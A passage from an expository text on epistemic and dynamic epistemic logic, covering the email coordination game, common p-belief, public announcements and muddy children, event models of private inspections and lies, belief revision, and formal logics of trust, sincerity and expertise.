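| A, B | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |
| B, A | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players would like to choose A in situation 1 and B in situation 2. But a player who chooses B alone loses 4, while a player who chooses A never loses anything. In situation 2, a player should therefore choose B only if the other chooses it with a probability above 2/3.

Ann's computer sends Bob a message in situation 2 and only then. His computer confirms automatically, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. If ε is 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average.

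However many messages get through, both players choose A. The argument goes step by step:

1. In situation 1, Ann chooses A, since B can never do better there.
2. If Bob has received nothing, situation 1 is more likely than a lost message, and Ann chooses A in situation 1. He chooses A.
3. If Ann has sent a message and received no reply, either her message got lost, with probability ε, or Bob's reply did, with probability (1 − ε)ε. Her message is the likelier casualty, with a probability of 1/(2 − ε), which is more than 1/2. In that case Bob has received nothing and chooses A. B would on average cost her more than 1, so she chooses A.
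4. If Bob has received a message but no confirmation of his reply, the same calculation applies. His reply probably got lost, which leaves Ann in the position of step 3, where she chooses A.

The reasoning in step 4 applies to every later case. A player who has heard nothing since sending a message thinks it more likely than not that the message got lost, and that the other player is therefore at the previous step. Both players therefore choose A even after seventeen confirmations, just as they would without any messages. If it were common knowledge that they are in situation 2, however, both choosing B would be an equilibrium.

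Rubinstein himself found this hard to reconcile with how people would act. *Faulty Communication* shows that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, or when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Other changes do remove it. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found that long exchanges do not occur if sending or reading messages lowers a player's payoff. Harvey Lederman attributes the result to the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. If each thinks it likely enough that the other might choose B against their own interest, a few messages let them coordinate on B.

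### Common p-belief

Step 3 also suggests a repair, which is to have the computers send no confirmations. In situation 2 Ann then sends a single message, which she believes will arrive with probability 1 − ε. If it arrives, Bob is certain of the situation and knows how confident Ann is. Both can now choose B, because Ann's expected payoff from B is 2(1 − ε) − 4ε, which is positive whenever ε is below 1/3. The players coordinate better than before even though they have fewer levels of knowledge.

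Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced common p-belief in 1989. An agent p-believes an event when she gives it a probability of at least p. An event is common p-belief when everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone p-believes that it has happened. Equivalently, then, an event E is common p-belief at a world if some p-evident event happens there and implies that everyone p-believes E.

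Without confirmations, "Ann's message arrived" is a p-evident event for p = 1 − ε, so when the message arrives, situation 2 is common (1 − ε)-belief. With confirmations, situation 2 is not common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Any event that occurs only in situation 2 has a shortest exchange of messages compatible with it. After that exchange, one player thinks it more likely that the exchange stopped a step earlier, and so gives the event a probability below 1/2. The event is therefore not p-evident for any such p.

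Monderer and Samet also show that the players come close to coordinating even with confirmations, if one judges their plans in advance. Suppose Ann plans to choose B in situation 2 and Bob plans to choose B if he gets a message. If ε is 0.01, Ann could gain only about 0.01 on average by changing her plan, because she is tempted to do so only when no reply comes, which is rare.

The agreement theorem also weakens gradually when common p-belief replaces common knowledge. If two people share a prior and their posteriors for an event E are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. Zvika Neeman obtained this bound by refining Monderer and Samet's theorem. At p = 1 the posteriors must be equal, as in Aumann's theorem.

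To see where the bound comes from, let C be the event that the posteriors are common p-belief, and let S_a and S_b be the sets of worlds where Ann and Bob p-believe C. Each set contains C, and C makes up at least a share p of it. Ann's posterior is the same throughout S_a, so it equals the share of S_a that E takes up. The same goes for Bob and S_b. Their posteriors differ most if E includes all of S_a outside C and none of S_b outside C:

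```
q_a − q_b   ≤   1 − [ P(C without E)/P(S_a) + P(C with E)/P(S_b) ]   ≤   1 − p
```

The sum in square brackets is an average of P(C)/P(S_a) and P(C)/P(S_b), weighted by the fractions of C outside and inside E. Both ratios are at least p, so the sum is too.

In Aumann's four-world example, the event {1, 2} is p-evident for p = 2/3 because, whenever it occurs, Ann is certain of it and Bob gives it probability 2/3. At both worlds, each is also certain of the other's posterior for the event they are assessing, so the posteriors 1/2 and 1/3 are common 2/3-belief. They differ by 1/6, which is within the theorem's bound of 1/3.

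### The sailboat

Generals and e-mail users lack common knowledge because their messages can get lost. Lederman argued in 2018 that even looking at something together does not give people common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) presents his example.

Two game show contestants, Roman and Columba, can see each other's faces and a stage between them. The hosts show a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another sailboat. Each contestant has a button. If the new mast is taller and both press, each wins $1,000. If the new mast isn't taller, or only one contestant presses, anyone who pressed pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, so anyone would say it is public that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

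But eyesight is inexact. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm to Columba. If it looks 299 cm to Columba, then for all Columba knows it looks 298 cm to Roman. After about 200 steps the chain reaches a world where the mast doesn't look taller than 100 cm. So it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even between perfect reasoners.

Williamson's clock argument against axiom 4 has a similar structure, but one can answer it by assuming that each person knows exactly how things look to them. That answer does not work against Lederman's argument. Suppose a world specifies how tall the mast looks to each contestant, with the two heights at most 1 cm apart, and each contestant knows exactly how tall it looks to him. Both accessibility relations are then equivalence relations, but the chain of worlds still continues down to the lowest heights.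 Lederman's argument requires only that people can't know exactly how things look to each other. Since this is true of almost all shared observation, he concludes that people never have common knowledge, but he doesn't think they need it to coordinate.

Daniel Immerman objected in 2021 that the chain needs every intermediate height to be a live possibility. If the contestants know that someone has stolen all the boats with masts between 100 and 300 cm, the chain can't continue past that gap. Immerman thinks people often have such knowledge. The objection limits the argument's scope, but people also coordinate on things they have no such knowledge about, like the size of a crowd.

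Bozdag and Roy accept that common knowledge fails and deny that publicity ever required it. They return to Lewis, whose definition of "common knowledge" actually concerns reasons to believe. Something is public, on this account, if there is a state of affairs A, such as two people facing each other across a lit stage, that meets four conditions:

- If A holds, everyone has reason to believe that it does.
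- Anyone with reason to believe A has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it too.
- Anyone with reason to believe A has reason to believe the public fact.
- Everyone shares standards of reasoning, so whatever A gives one person reason to believe, it gives the others reason to believe, and each has reason to think so.

Under these conditions, Roman has reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe that Columba has reason to believe it, and so on at every level. An agent can have reason to believe something without being able to rule out that it is false.

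A plausibility model makes the point precise. At the actual world both contestants find 300 cm most plausible, but neither can rule out slightly smaller or larger heights. At those neighbouring worlds, the other contestant can't rule out heights still further from 300 cm. Knowledge depends on every world an agent can't rule out, and a chain of such worlds eventually reaches heights below 100 cm, whereas reasons depend on the most plausible world, and a chain of most plausible worlds stays at 300 cm.

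The reply assumes, without showing, that the view of the stage meets Lewis's conditions. It also depends on which heights the contestants find plausible. If Roman thought the mast was at least as likely to look a centimetre shorter to Columba as to look the same, each further level of his beliefs about their beliefs would allow a lower height, just as each further level of knowledge does. But people normally assume that others see what they see. Even if the mast looks 298 cm tall to Roman and 301 cm tall to Columba, each can suppose that the other sees the same height, so neither chain of beliefs comes anywhere near 100 cm.

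Much less is enough to decide whether to press the button. If the mast is clearly taller than 100 cm, a contestant gains on average by pressing when the other presses with a probability above 1/11.

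## Events that inform some agents and not others

In Aumann's four-world example, Ann and Bob came to agree by announcing their probabilities, and some of the announcements ruled out a world. Dynamic epistemic logic represents such steps in the formal language by adding operators for events. A formula is true after an event if it is true in the model as changed by that event.

### Public announcements

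A public announcement is a true statement that all agents hear, and that they see one another hear. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Jan Plaza published the first logic of public announcements in 1989. The formula [φ!]ψ means "after a public announcement of φ, ψ is true". Let M|φ be the model that remains when we delete every world of M where φ is false and leave the other worlds, their atoms and the links between them as they were. Then:

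```
M, w ⊨ [φ!]ψ   iff   φ is false at w, or M|φ, w ⊨ ψ
```

Where φ is false, nobody can truthfully announce it, so [φ!]ψ counts as true there for every ψ.

Suppose that in the two-world model of the sale, a mechanic tells Ann and Bob together that the car is sound. This deletes w2, the world where the car is faulty. Bob now considers only w1 possible, so he knows that the car is sound. No chain of links leads from w1 to another world, so it is also common knowledge between them that the car is sound.

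Four reduction axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) lists, translate formulas with announcements into formulas without them:

```
[φ!]p         ↔  (φ → p)                  for any atom p
[φ!]¬ψ        ↔  (φ → ¬[φ!]ψ)
[φ!](ψ ∧ χ)   ↔  ([φ!]ψ ∧ [φ!]χ)
[φ!]K_a ψ     ↔  (φ → K_a [φ!]ψ)
```

Only the axiom for K_a needs much of a proof. If φ is false at a world w, both sides are true there. If φ is true at w, the left side means that ψ is true in M|φ at every world agent a considers possible there, which is every v in M where φ is true and w R_a v. The right side means that [φ!]ψ is true in M at every v with w R_a v. This holds automatically where φ is false, and where φ is true it means that ψ is true in M|φ. Both sides therefore require ψ to be true in M|φ at the same worlds.

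For example, [s!]K_b s becomes s → K_b[s!]s, and then s → K_b(s → s). The last formula is valid, so Bob comes to know that the car is sound whenever someone announces it.

Applying the axioms repeatedly moves the announcement past one operator at a time, until it reaches the atoms and disappears. Announcements therefore add nothing to what the language of knowledge can express, and adding the four axioms to a complete proof system for S5 gives a complete system for the logic with announcements.

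Common knowledge is an exception to this pattern. After an announcement of φ, ψ is common knowledge if it is true at the end of every chain of links that stays among the φ-worlds. The ordinary operator C covers all chains, including those through worlds the announcement would delete, and formulas without announcements cannot in general express the restriction to φ-worlds. Johan van Benthem, Jan van Eijck and Barteld Kooi restored the translation in 2006 by replacing C with an operator for common knowledge relative to a condition, which covers only the chains where the condition holds.

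### The muddy children

Three children have been playing in the mud. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks every child who knows whether her own forehead is muddy to step forward. Nobody does. He asks again, and some of the children step forward. When he asks a third time, the rest do. How many are muddy?

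Three digits represent a world, with 1 for a muddy child and 0 for a clean one. In 110, for example, the first two children are muddy. There are eight worlds, and a child can't tell two worlds apart if they differ only in her own digit.

| What happens | Worlds it deletes | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| The father speaks | 000 | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| Nobody steps forward | 100, 010, 001 | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
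| Some step forward, but not all | 111 | 110, 101, 011 |

At 100, the first child would see two clean foreheads. Since the father has ruled out 000, she would know that she was muddy and step forward. Nobody does, so there cannot be exactly one muddy child.

At 110, the first child sees one muddy forehead and initially considers both 110 and 010 possible. The silence after the first request rules out 010, so at the second request she knows that she is muddy, and by the same reasoning so does the second child. The third child sees two muddy foreheads and still can't tell 110 from 111. At 111 every child would see two muddy foreheads, so nobody would step forward at the second request. Since the first two children do, the third child can work out by the third request that she is clean.

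At 110 every child can see mud, so each already knows what the father announces. But the first child can't rule out 010, where the second child would see no mud and could not rule out 000. So the first child doesn't know that the second knows that someone is muddy. The father's statement makes it common knowledge. Without it, each child at each of the eight worlds would consider possible the world that differs only in her own digit. No child would know whether she was muddy, so none would step forward at any world, and their silence would rule nothing out, however often he asked.

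### Statements that make themselves false

When nobody steps forward the first time, the children in effect announce that none of them knows whether she is muddy. This is true in state 110, and once all three have seen that nobody stepped forward, the two muddy children know that they are muddy.

The simplest statement of this kind is the Moore sentence, named after G. E. Moore, such as "the car is sound and Bob does not know it", or s ∧ ¬K_b s. In the two-world model it is true at w1 and false at w2. Announcing it deletes w2, so Bob then knows that the car is sound, which makes the sentence false. He has learned that it was true before the announcement. An announcement therefore doesn't always make its content common knowledge. It does so when the formula is successful, meaning that it is true after every announcement of it. Any formula built from atoms and negated atoms with "and", "or"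 and K is successful, because deleting worlds can't make such a formula false.

The Fitch paradox also relies on a Moore sentence. Suppose every truth can be known, but p is an unknown truth. Then "p, and nobody knows p" is also a truth, so somebody could know it. That person would know both p and that nobody knows p, which is impossible. So if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. One response is to read "can be known" as "is known after some announcement". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on this reading an agent can always come to know whether a plain fact is true, but can never come to know the Moore sentence about it.

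For a single agent whose knowledge obeys S5, Moore sentences turn out to be the only source of the trouble. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proves that the following conditions on a formula φ are equivalent:

- The agent can't know φ in any model.
- φ is equivalent to the Moore sentence φ ∧ ¬K φ.
- Wherever φ is true, announcing it deletes at least one world.
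- Wherever φ is true, announcing it often enough makes it false.

Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard had already shown in 2010 that unknowability is equivalent to the two conditions about announcements. If the agent can't know φ, then wherever φ is true she considers some world possible where it is false, and announcing φ deletes that world. Since φ contains finitely many atoms, we can merge the worlds in her cell that agree on all of them, leaving finitely many. The deletions must therefore end, which can happen only when φ is false. Conversely, if she can know φ, there is a model consisting only of a cell in which she knows it. Announcing φ there deletes nothing, so φ stays true after any number of announcements.

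Bob cannot know a Moore sentence about himself, but he can sometimes know a disjunction of two such sentences. For example, he can know that "either the engine is sound and Bob does not know it, or the gearbox is sound and Bob does not know it", because he may know that at least one of them is sound without knowing which.

A statement can be unknowable to one agent but knowable to another. For example, Ann can know that "Ann knows the car is sound, and Bob does not know that she knows", but Bob can't. Yamada extends the equivalence between unknowability and the Moore form to several agents. He only conjectures that the conditions about announcements also extend, with common knowledge in place of the single agent's knowledge.

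### Event models and the product update

Ann doesn't see Bob's secret inspection, so it is not a public announcement. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki found a way to model such events. Agents can be unsure which event is taking place, just as they can be unsure which world is actual, so the same kind of model can represent both kinds of uncertainty.

An event model consists of a finite, non-empty set of events, a relation Q_a on the events for each agent a, and a precondition pre(e) for each event e. The relation links e to f when a, while e is happening, considers it possible that f is happening. The precondition is a formula that has to be true for the event to take place. The product update combines an event model with a Kripke model into a new Kripke model:

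- Its worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that pre(e) is true at w.
- Agent a's relation links (w, e) to (v, f) when w R_a v and e Q_a f.
- An atom is true at (w, e) when it is true at w.

An agent can therefore tell two outcomes apart if she could already tell the worlds apart or if she can tell the events apart.

For the car, start with the two-world model and take three events:

| Event | What happens | Precondition |
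|---|---|---|
| e_s | Bob's inspection finds the car sound | s |
| e_f | Bob's inspection finds the car faulty | ¬s |
| e_n | nothing | none (always true) |

Bob can tell the three events apart, so his relation links each only to itself. Ann can't, so hers links every event to every event. Two worlds and three events make six pairs, but (w1, e_f) and (w2, e_s) drop out because an inspection can't find a sound car faulty or a faulty one sound. The remaining four are the worlds of the inspection model from the section on asymmetric information:

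```
   SI = (w1, e_s) ————— a ————— SN = (w1, e_n)
                                      |
                                      b
                                      |
   FI = (w2, e_f) ————— a ————— FN = (w2, e_n)
```

Ann can tell w1 from w2, so her links connect only pairs with the same first member. Bob can't tell w1 from w2, but he can tell the events apart, so his only link connects the two worlds where nothing happened. The product update doesn't change atoms, so an event that changes facts also has to specify its effects. Here e_s and e_f make the atom i, "Bob has had the car inspected", true.

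Ann's relation links e_s to e_f because an event model represents only what she could tell from the event itself. She already knows that her car is sound, so she knows that no inspection has found it faulty. The update adds this prior knowledge, which is why (w1, e_f) disappears. The same event model can therefore be applied to a seller who knows nothing about her own car. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026) uses an event model with the same structure for Anne, who may or may not have read a letter while Bob was not looking. Neither of them knows at first what the letter contains, and the update again yields four worlds.

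Event models have reduction axioms too, and only the one for knowledge differs much from its counterpart above. Writing [e]ψ for "after event e, ψ is true", it is:

```
[e]K_a ψ  ↔  ( pre(e) → K_a[f]ψ for every event f with e Q_a f )
```

After a successful inspection, Ann does not know that Bob knows that the car is sound. For her to know this, the axiom requires that, as far as she can tell, Bob knows that the car is sound after each of the three events. He does after e_s, and she can ignore e_f because she knows that it can't happen to a sound car. But he doesn't know it after e_n.

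Removing e_n from the event model makes the inspection open. Ann sees the mechanic arrive, although she doesn't hear his report. Only (w1, e_s) and (w2, e_f) remain, and both agents can tell them apart, so the condition of the car is now common knowledge. A neighbour who also saw the mechanic but knows nothing about the car would learn only that Bob knows whether it is sound. A public announcement has an even simpler event model, with a single event.

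The extra power of event models makes reasoning computationally harder. Adding public announcements to S5 does not change the complexity class of deciding whether a formula can be true. But with event models over arbitrary Kripke models, even checking whether a formula is true at a given world is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### An inspection Ann does not suspect

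Ann can also be certain that nothing is going on. The event model represents this if her relation leads from each of the three events to e_n alone and everything else stays the same. If Bob's inspection takes place, she then wrongly believes that nothing has happened.

The four worlds and Bob's links are the same as before. Ann's relation now leads from (w1, e_s) to the pairs (v, f) with w1 R_a v and f = e_n, so only to (w1, e_n). Likewise, it leads from (w2, e_f) only to (w2, e_n). This is the KD45 model from the section on asymmetric information, in which Ann wrongly believes at SI that Bob can't tell whether the car is sound.

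Ann's false belief comes from the event. Her relation in the original model was an equivalence relation, so everything she believed there was true. But in the event model, e_s is not accessible to her from itself, so the resulting world is not accessible to her from itself either. If both relations had been reflexive, the product would have been reflexive too, and she could not have had a false belief.

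### Lies

Public announcements are true by definition, so a lie needs a different treatment. Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld, who developed a logic of announcements independently of Plaza, also allowed untrue ones. What matters on their approach is that the hearers take the statement to be true. An event model can express this with two events:

| Event | What Ann does | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
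| e_t | says truthfully that the car is sound | K_a s |
| e_l | says falsely that the car is sound | K_a ¬s |

The preconditions concern Ann's knowledge because a sincere speaker asserts what she believes she knows. For example, suppose that Ann and Bob each hold a card that is either red or white and see only their own. Ann says, "We do not both have white cards." The truth of this statement excludes only one of the four possible deals. But Ann can know it is true only if her own card is red, so Bob can infer its color.

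In the sale, Ann can tell e_t from e_l, while Bob's relation leads from both events to e_t. Starting from the two-world model, the product has two worlds:

```
   (w2, e_l) ————— b ————▶ (w1, e_t)
    s false                  s true
```

If the car is faulty and Ann lies, Bob believes that it is sound and that Ann knows it is sound. The drawing has the same shape as the one for Bob and the garage that mixed up its files, but this model includes Ann's own beliefs, and she knows both that the car is faulty and that Bob has been fooled. We have to represent the speaker's point of view, because if we removed every agent's links to worlds where the car is faulty, Ann would believe her own lie.

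The model assumes that Bob takes Ann at her word. Whether he ought to is a question for the next section.

### Hearers who believed the opposite

Suppose Bob noticed the rattle on the test drive and is sure that the car is faulty, so his belief relation leads from both worlds to w2. In fact the car is sound, and Ann truthfully says so. After the update, the worlds Bob considers possible should be the pairs (w2, f), where f is an event he takes to be happening. The only such event is e_t, but e_t can't take place at w2. So he considers no world possible, and by the truth clause for belief he believes everything, including that the car is both sound and faulty.

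Public announcements have the same defect. If an agent believes φ, a true announcement of ¬φ leaves her believing every formula. This cannot happen to knowledge when announcements are true, because nobody can know a falsehood, but it can happen when they are lies. If Bob knows that the car is faulty and Ann says that it is sound, he must treat her statement as truthful in the event model, and again no world remains.

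One could admit only announcements that every hearer considers possible. That keeps beliefs consistent, but it excludes the case that needed explaining, in which someone learns that she was wrong. The usual remedy is to let agents rank events by plausibility, as they rank worlds. In Baltag and Smets's version, the new event takes priority over old opinions. Among the pairs an agent can't tell apart, (w, e) is more plausible than (v, f) in either of two cases:

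- She finds e more plausible than f.
- She finds e and f equally plausible, and w more plausible than v.

Suppose Bob ranks e_t above e_l without ruling either out. If he thought the car was probably faulty but could not exclude that it was sound, his cell contains both (w1, e_t) and (w2, e_l). The first is now more plausible, so he changes his mind and believes that the car is sound. If the engine later fails, only (w2, e_l) remains, and he concludes that Ann lied. If he knew from the start that the car was faulty, (w2, e_l) is the only world in his cell, and he knows at once that Ann lied.

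The secret inspection works the same way. If Ann merely ranks e_n above the other two events, then after the update she ranks SN above SI and FN above FI. This is the recoverable version of her mistake from the section on asymmetric information.

A ranking can change in more than one way. In the garage example, Bob ranked g (no mix-up, car sound) above f (mix-up, car faulty), and f above l (mix-up, car sound). Suppose he now hears there was a mix-up. A lexicographic upgrade moves all worlds with a mix-up above the rest and otherwise keeps the old order. A conservative upgrade moves only the most plausible of them to the top. The table compares both upgrades with deleting g, as a public announcement would, and shows what Bob believes if he then learns more from a true announcement.

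| Response to "there was a mix-up" | New order | Then told "the car is sound" | Then told "there was no mix-up after all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete g | f > l | still believes in the mix-up | believes everything |
| Lexicographic upgrade | f > l > g | still believes in the mix-up | believes the car is sound |
| Conservative upgrade | f > g > l | stops believing in the mix-up | believes the car is sound |

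In all three cases he first comes to believe that the car is faulty, and the cases differ only once he learns something else. The lexicographic upgrade suits a source he trusts firmly but not absolutely. Under the conservative upgrade, he gives up the news about the files as soon as he hears that the car is sound, although both could be true.

### Losing a belief without gaining its opposite

Re-ranking can replace a belief with its opposite, but people often just stop believing something, which logicians call belief contraction. For example, Bob believes that the car is sound, but after a friend remarks that it might be faulty, he no longer has an opinion.

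Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, show that plausibility-based event models can't represent this simple case. Bob initially finds the sound world, w1, more plausible than the faulty one, w2, and the remark should make them equally plausible to him. If he has no opinion after the update, his most plausible world-event pairs must include some (w1, e) and some (w2, f), which are then equally plausible. By the priority rule, e and f must be equally plausible, and so must w1 and w2, which contradicts his initial ranking. Any event either leaves that ranking in place or overrides it with another strict ranking.

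The result applies to updates that come from event models. An operation that edits the ranking directly could still put the best faulty world level with the best sound one. But giving up event models would be a real loss, because they made it possible to treat private and suspected events.

Belardinelli and Zhang return to ordinary Kripke models and add possibilities instead of deleting them. After a public remark that φ might be false, an agent who believed φ also considers possible every world where φ is false. An agent who didn't believe φ considers the same worlds possible as before. In the two-world garage model, Bob's belief relation led from f and g only to g. After the remark that the car might be faulty, it also leads to f, so he believes neither that the car is sound nor that it is faulty. The operation has its own reduction axioms, and the resulting logic is complete. Consistent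 beliefs stay consistent, since no links disappear.

Remarks of this kind can also be self-refuting. Suppose someone tells Bob, "It might be that the car is faulty and you believe that it is sound." If the car was faulty and Bob did believe it was sound, the remark makes him stop believing that, so the situation it described no longer holds. The weaker remark "It might be that the car is faulty and you do not believe that it is" avoids this problem. If the car is faulty and Bob does not believe it, both are still true after the remark, because adding possibilities can't give him a new belief about a plain fact.

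One drawback is that the agent adds every world where φ is false, however far-fetched. If the model contains a world where the car is faulty and Ann has stolen it, the remark that the car might be faulty also makes Bob stop believing that Ann owns it. Bob could use a plausibility order to decide which worlds with a faulty car to take seriously, but this approach doesn't include one. It also drops all conditions on the belief relation, so agents can be wrong about their own beliefs. For instance, an employer may sincerely think that he doesn't regard one sex as better qualified, even though his hiring shows that he does.

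Belardinelli and Zhang model remarks that only some agents hear by giving each agent a second relation on events, which represents the possibilities an event raises, as distinct from those it merely leaves open. The resulting logic extends standard dynamic epistemic logic and is also complete. It can describe a case where a friend privately hints to Bob that the car might be faulty, while Ann still believes that Bob is sure it is sound.

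## Trust in what another agent says

In the event model of a lie, Bob believes Ann because the modeller drew his relation that way. No formula in that model expresses that he trusts her, or that he trusts her about the engine but not the mileage. Churn-Jung Liau's *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003) introduced a trust operator, and many later papers either extend or criticize his logic.

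### Belief, information and trust

Liau's logic goes by the name BIT, after its three operators:

- B_b φ: Bob believes φ. This operator obeys KD45.
- I_ba φ: Ann has told Bob φ. This operator obeys only K and D, so Ann has also told Bob whatever follows from what she said, and she can't have told him both φ and ¬φ. What she has told him may be false.
- T_ba φ: Bob trusts Ann's judgment on φ.

The central axiom connects all three:

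```
(B_b I_ba φ ∧ T_ba φ) → B_b φ
```

If Bob believes that Ann has told him φ, and he trusts her on φ, then he believes φ. Another axiom, T_ba φ → B_b T_ba φ, makes agents aware of their own trust.

Suppose Ann's car is faulty and she tells Bob that it is sound (s). The model needs only two worlds, f, where the car is faulty, and g, where it is sound. In both, she has told him s, so the relation for I_ba leads from each world only to g, where s is true. If Bob does not trust her, his belief relation may lead from each world to both, in which case he has no opinion. If he trusts her on s, the central axiom requires B_b s, so his relation can lead only to g. At f he then has the same false belief that he had when the garage mixed up its files. No axiom leads from T_ba φ and I_ba φ to φ, so Bob can trust Ann even when what she tells him is false.

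The central axiom also implies that if Bob knows Ann called the car sound and still doesn't believe it is, he does not trust her on that. If Ann and a mechanic contradict each other, Bob can't trust both on what they said, because he would then believe a statement and its negation.

### Why trust has neighbourhood semantics

If Liau had interpreted T_ba with an accessibility relation, like the other operators, it would satisfy axiom K, and Bob would trust Ann on every consequence of the statements he trusts her on. But suppose Bob thinks that a seller who admits a fault is probably honest about the rest. He may then trust Ann on "the engine is faulty but the gearbox is new" and not on "the gearbox is new", although the longer statement implies the shorter one.

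Trusting an agent on each of two statements should not always imply trusting that agent on their conjunction either. *Trust-based belief change*, by Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel, gives the example of an investor, Bill, who trusts Mary's judgment on whether a stock will rise. He therefore trusts her on "it will rise" and on "it will not rise", but not on the contradiction "it will and it won't".

Neighbourhood semantics avoids both results. It assigns to each world w a collection N_ba(w) of sets of worlds, and T_ba φ is true when the set of worlds where φ is true belongs to that collection:

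```
M, w ⊨ T_ba φ   iff   ‖φ‖ ∈ N_ba(w)
```

The collection lists the propositions on which Bob trusts Ann. It can contain a set without containing any larger set, so Bob can trust Ann on a proposition without trusting her on its consequences. It can also contain two sets but not their overlap, so he can trust her on two propositions without trusting her on their conjunction.

The central axiom corresponds to a condition on models. For any set S in N_ba(w), if S contains every world reachable from w by a step along Bob's belief relation followed by a step along the relation for I_ba, then S must also contain every world that Bob's belief relation reaches from w. In the faulty-car model the two steps always end at g, so if {g} is in N_ba(w), Bob's belief relation can reach no world other than g from w.

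Logically equivalent formulas are true at the same worlds, so Bob trusts Ann on both or on neither. Even this requirement may be too strong. Genco (2024) points out in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* that people may trust a program from an official website but distrust a pirated copy with identical code.

### Can belief replace trust?

It is tempting to do without the extra operator and define trust as a belief about what Ann's statements show:

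```
T_ba φ   :=   B_b(I_ba φ → φ)
```

On this definition, Bob trusts Ann on φ when he believes that if she has told him φ, then φ is true. Liau's two axioms become theorems. If Bob trusts Ann on φ and believes that she has told him φ, it follows by distribution that he believes φ. If he trusts her on φ, it follows by positive introspection that he believes he trusts her.

The definition fails when a hearer is sure that Ann will never say φ. Let φ be "the car once belonged to the Queen". Ann does not say this in any world Bob considers possible, so "if she has told him, it is true" holds in all of them. By the definition, he therefore trusts her on φ, even if he would not believe her if she said it. He also believes that if she has told him, it is false. He likewise trusts, on every subject, any stranger he is sure will never speak to him.

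The definition also fails when Bob already believes φ. If he can see that the car is red, he believes "if she says it is red, it is red" about any speaker, so by this definition he trusts even known liars on everything he already believes.

Conditional belief solves part of the problem. If Bob ranks the worlds where Ann makes a certain statement as the least plausible, without excluding them, we can ask whether the statement is true in the most plausible of those worlds. He may be equally sure that she won't say "the car is faulty" and that she won't say "the car once belonged to the Queen". But he would believe her if she admitted a fault, and would not if she mentioned the Queen. Conditional belief captures this difference, which the simple "if" does not. Conditional belief still does not help with the red car, or with statements that Bob has completely ruled out Ann making.

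Liau's own operator avoids these results because trust on φ doesn't follow from any belief about φ. As a result, the axioms constrain trust only weakly. They do not even imply that if Bob trusts Ann on φ, he believes "if she has told me φ, then φ", because the central axiom applies only when he believes that she has told him φ. If he isn't sure whether her letter arrived, he can trust her on φ and still consider it possible that she has told him φ and that φ is false.

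Liau also defined a stronger notion, cautious trust:

```
B_b( (I_ba φ → B_a φ) ∧ (B_a φ → φ) )
```

Bob cautiously trusts Ann on φ if he believes two conditionals: if she has told him φ, she believes it, and if she believes φ, it is true. *Trust, Belief and Honesty* (Pearce and Uridia, 2015) shows that cautious trust can hold vacuously. In a situation similar to one in the paper's model, Bob is sure that the car is faulty, that Ann believes it is faulty, and that she has told him so. He is also sure that she has neither told him that the car is sound nor believes that it is. Both conditionals are therefore true in every world he considers possible, so he cautiously trusts her on "the car is sound". Liau's axioms also allow him to trust her on it in the ordinary sense.

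Pearce and Uridia therefore add an axiom, T_ba φ → B_b B_a φ, so that if Bob trusts Ann on φ, he believes that she believes it. In a weaker version they also study, he believes only that she does not disbelieve it. Both versions remove the vacuous case, but they make it hard to trust someone on an open question. Before Ann has answered, Bob may want to trust her on "sound" and on "faulty". Under the stronger axiom he would have to believe that she believes both, which KD45 does not allow. Under the weaker one he would have to believe that she has no opinion, so there would be little point in asking her.

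The choice of axioms depends on whether trust means being ready to believe someone or accepting what they have actually said. Liau's operator expresses readiness, while the added axioms suit acceptance.

### Sincerity, competence and action

Cautious trust combines trust in Ann's sincerity ("if she says it, she believes it") with trust in her competence ("if she believes it, it is true"). In the sale, Bob knows that Ann knows whether the car is sound, so only her sincerity is in doubt. Pearce and Uridia describe the opposite case, in which a buyer at a flea market believes that the trader honestly thinks an appliance works, but notices signs of damage and turns it down.

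Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, treat sincerity alone. Write T^s_ba φ for "Bob trusts Ann to be sincere about φ". Their main axiom is the one that Pearce and Uridia add:

```
T^s_ba φ → B_b B_a φ
```

Bob can trust someone's sincerity about φ without believing φ himself. For example, he can think that someone is a good mechanic and still trust the sincerity of a friend who says the opposite. He can also trust two witnesses who contradict each other, since one may be honestly mistaken. But he can't trust a single witness on both φ and ¬φ, because a sincere person does not contradict herself. In Liau's logic, by contrast, Bob can trust Ann on both φ and ¬φ, but once two people have told him contradictory things, he can't trust both.

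Leturc and Bonnet interpret their operator with an accessibility relation, so trust in an agent's sincerity about a statement does extend to the statement's logical consequences. They defend this by assuming that the agents are rational. The assumption suits sincerity better than reliability. If Ann sincerely says that the engine is faulty but the gearbox is new, she presumably believes that the gearbox is new.

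Competence does not depend on who is listening. Singleton (2021), in *A Logic of Expertise*, defines expertise as a property of the source alone. A source has expertise on φ if it can determine whether φ is true in every possible world, and not just in the actual one. A mechanic who calls every car sound is right about a sound car but has no expertise. Singleton proves that the definition matches S5 knowledge:

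```
the source has expertise on φ   iff   φ → K φ is true at every world
```

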